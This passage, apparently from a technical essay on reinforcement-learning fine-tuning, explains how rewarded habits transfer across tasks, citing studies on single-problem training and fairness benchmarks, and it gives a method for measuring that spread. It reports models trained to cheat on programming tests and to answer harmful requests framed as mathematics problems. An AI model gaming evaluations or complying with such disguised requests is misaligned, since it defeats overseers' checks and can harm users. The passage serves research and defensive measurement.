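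The gains extended well beyond the training problem's subject. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy from 39.0% to 63.4% in geometry, from 37.1% to 89.5% in algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% in number theory. It also raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a benchmark outside mathematics, from 48.0% to 55.8%. A problem's subject did not reliably predict where it would help most. One number theory problem brought number theory accuracy to 66.1%, while a precalculus problem brought it to 82.3%, though the second figure comes from much later in training.

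Some of this improvement came from better formatting. The untrained model often failed to present its answer properly, and for some training problems the researchers attribute most of the gain to correcting that. Training with only a term that encourages varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy by 27.4 percentage points. This weakens the case that training on one problem improves mathematical reasoning, but it matters less here because a format is more like a comment phrase than reasoning ability is, and the better formatting evidently carried over to hundreds of other problems.

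Wang and colleagues also counted responses that contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate", words the reward did not check for. On the test problems, these words became more common after about 1,250 steps of training on a single problem, but slightly rarer when the model trained on all 1,209. Another trait from the single-problem run did not spread to the test problems. Late in the run, the model's answers to the wind problem turned into gibberish in several languages mixed with correct steps, but its answers to test problems remained readable and were 74% accurate. The gibberish presumably depended on features specific to the wind problem, which the model had by then attempted more than a million times.

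Accuracy gains depended on how often the model initially succeeded. Training on a single problem usually raised accuracy on the 500-problem benchmark by 28 to 38 percentage points. The gains were only 18.0 and 9.0 points for two problems, one too hard and the other with a wrong listed answer. The model almost never produced the listed answer to either, so rewards were too rare to reinforce much.

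The base model mattered too. Training on the wind problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 40.8% to 45.8% on the same benchmark, and training on the full set of problems raised it only to 43.2%. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* that a model can improve markedly in mathematics under GRPO without improving in medicine. Transfer from a single problem is possible, but a trainer cannot assume it for every model and kind of task.

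### One question and five bias benchmarks

A reasoning habit can spread in the same way. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions about people that can't be answered from the description given, so the correct choice is "Not enough information". Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, trained five base models with GRPO on a single BBQ question. They tested the models on the rest of BBQ and on four other bias benchmarks. They also tried putting the question and its answer in the prompt instead of training on it. The table gives accuracy for the one question they used with all five models, and the averages over the other four benchmarks are calculated from the published scores.

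| Base model | BBQ before | BBQ after training | BBQ with the example in the prompt | Other four before | Other four after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 51.4% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.0% | 96.4% | 68.6% | 14.7% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 3.7% | 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.0% | 97.8% | 54.8% | 0.0% | 72.6% |

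The choice of question made little difference. With Qwen 2.5, eight questions led to BBQ scores between 87.8% and 92.9%, and most of the gain came within the first few dozen steps. Deng and colleagues traced the improvement to the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The models had learned a general pattern of noting that evidence was missing, and they used it for every social category in the benchmark. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks mostly measure this one pattern and that a model that passes them has not become fair.

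Mistral's score of 0.0% on BBQ probably means that the base model rarely gave an answer in the required format, since guessing among the three options would score about 33%. The model could already choose correctly, because an example in the prompt raised its score to 54.8% with no change to its parameters. A benchmark accuracy of zero is therefore poor evidence that the underlying habit has a starting rate of zero, and Mistral's score probably doesn't contradict the rule that GRPO cannot reinforce what never appears.

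Two of the same researchers also worked on *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026), which studied the reverse case by training aligned models with GRPO on one biased example. According to PulseAugur's *Single biased example can break LLM alignment, study finds*, the models then reasoned from stereotypes about other attributes and on other benchmarks. Extensive earlier training toward fair answers did not confine the stereotyping to the example's topic.

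In the fairness experiment, the habit determined whether an answer earned the full reward, so the training signal was much stronger than that from a bonus of 0.02 in a group with both right and wrong answers. The experiment also tested spread to new topics more than to new kinds of task, because the benchmarks use similar multiple-choice questions. The closest parallel for the comment phrase is its spread from one supplier's programming tasks to another's.

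### Rewarded behavior in a changed context

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by rewarding helpful answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalizing such answers when the requests were in plain form. After 60 steps, the share of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form had risen from 8% to 82%. The share rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and barely for requests that were plain, began with "Hypothetically" or were framed as a scene in a story.

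The partial spread to code fits the idea of overlapping features, since a coding request resembles a mathematics problem more than a story request does. Because of the penalty, the experiment is a poor guide to how far a trait would spread without one. Plain environments do not penalize a comment phrase, so no similar penalty would limit its spread. The backdoors in the previous section, which stayed hidden without their triggers, are also a poor guide.

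In a second experiment, which had no such penalty, Khursheed and colleagues trained the same model in programming environments where it could earn the reward by cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on separate short programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions. The rate rose only slightly on a similarly altered set of software repair tasks and on text tasks with exploitable grading rules. The text tasks left less room for an increase because the model often exploited them before this training. Even so, the result suggests that a rewarded habit can stay partly confined to the environments that rewarded it, even without a penalty elsewhere.

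A remedy applied in one environment can also fail to carry over to another. In some runs with models that had earlier learned a written set of rules, the researchers devoted about a quarter of each training step to conversational questions about those rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. The models cheated on the programming tasks as much as before. Likewise, penalizing "nice and tidy" in chat might not reduce it in code. All these runs used one model and trained a small add-on to its parameters, so training effects may carry over more or less in other setups.

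### Testing for spread

A trainer can measure how far the phrase has spread by counting how often it appears, before and after training, in responses to tasks that never rewarded it. A text search is enough for this, so no grader is needed. The prompts should include other programming languages, tasks from other suppliers and ordinary user requests, because neither a task's subject nor its apparent similarity to the rewarded tasks reliably predicted transfer in the experiments above.

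The trainer also has to vary the cues that mark the paying environments. A cue might be a supplier's prompt template, a system prompt, a particular way of stating the function to write, or an unusual output format. If the phrase depends on such a cue, a test on ordinary prompts will find nothing, and the phrase will reappear as soon as a user's prompt resembles the template. The test therefore needs two versions of each task, one with the cues and one without:

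| Tasks | With the cues | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| From paying environments | Whether the model learned the trait | Whether the trait depends on the cues |
| Never paid | Whether the cues alone bring out the trait | Whether the trait has spread generally |

OpenAI's comparison of samples with and without the Nerdy prompt was a test of this kind.

The control run without the bonus is needed here too, because reinforcement learning can change unrelated behavior in any environment. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a stereotyping rate of 14.40% on harmless prompts after GRPO-style training, compared with 4.91% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), however, the overall bias score of a one-billion-parameter model barely changed over 1,400 steps with verifiable rewards, from 0.599 to 0.594. The models and measures differ,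 so neither result gives a baseline for another run.

The trainer can estimate the transfer ratio by comparing the runs with and without the bonus. Suppose the phrase starts at 1% everywhere and reaches 1.2% on all tasks in the run without the bonus. In the run with it, the phrase reaches 60% on tasks that give the bonus, 20% on other tasks with the cues and 4% on other tasks without them. In log-odds, the bonus then accounts for a rise of about 4.8 on the bonus tasks, 3.0 on the others with the cues and 1.2 on those without. Dividing each of the last two rises by the first gives transfer ratios of about 0.63 and 0.26. Even on tasks without the cues, the phrase is more than three times as common as in the control run, though comparing only the raw rates of 60% and 4% would make the habit look almost fully confined to the bonus tasks.

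Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 outputs from each model, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power. Detecting a difference between 1% and 5% takes about 280. These figures assume independent outputs, so it is better to sample once from each of many prompts than many times from a few. Both runs again need several seeds.

The measurement is worth repeating at later checkpoints and after any fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. The rate on other tasks can keep climbing after the rate on the rewarded tasks has nearly peaked. Before reusing the model's outputs, the trainer can search them for the phrase and for any other words that are more common than in the control run, since rewarding one word can make others more common.
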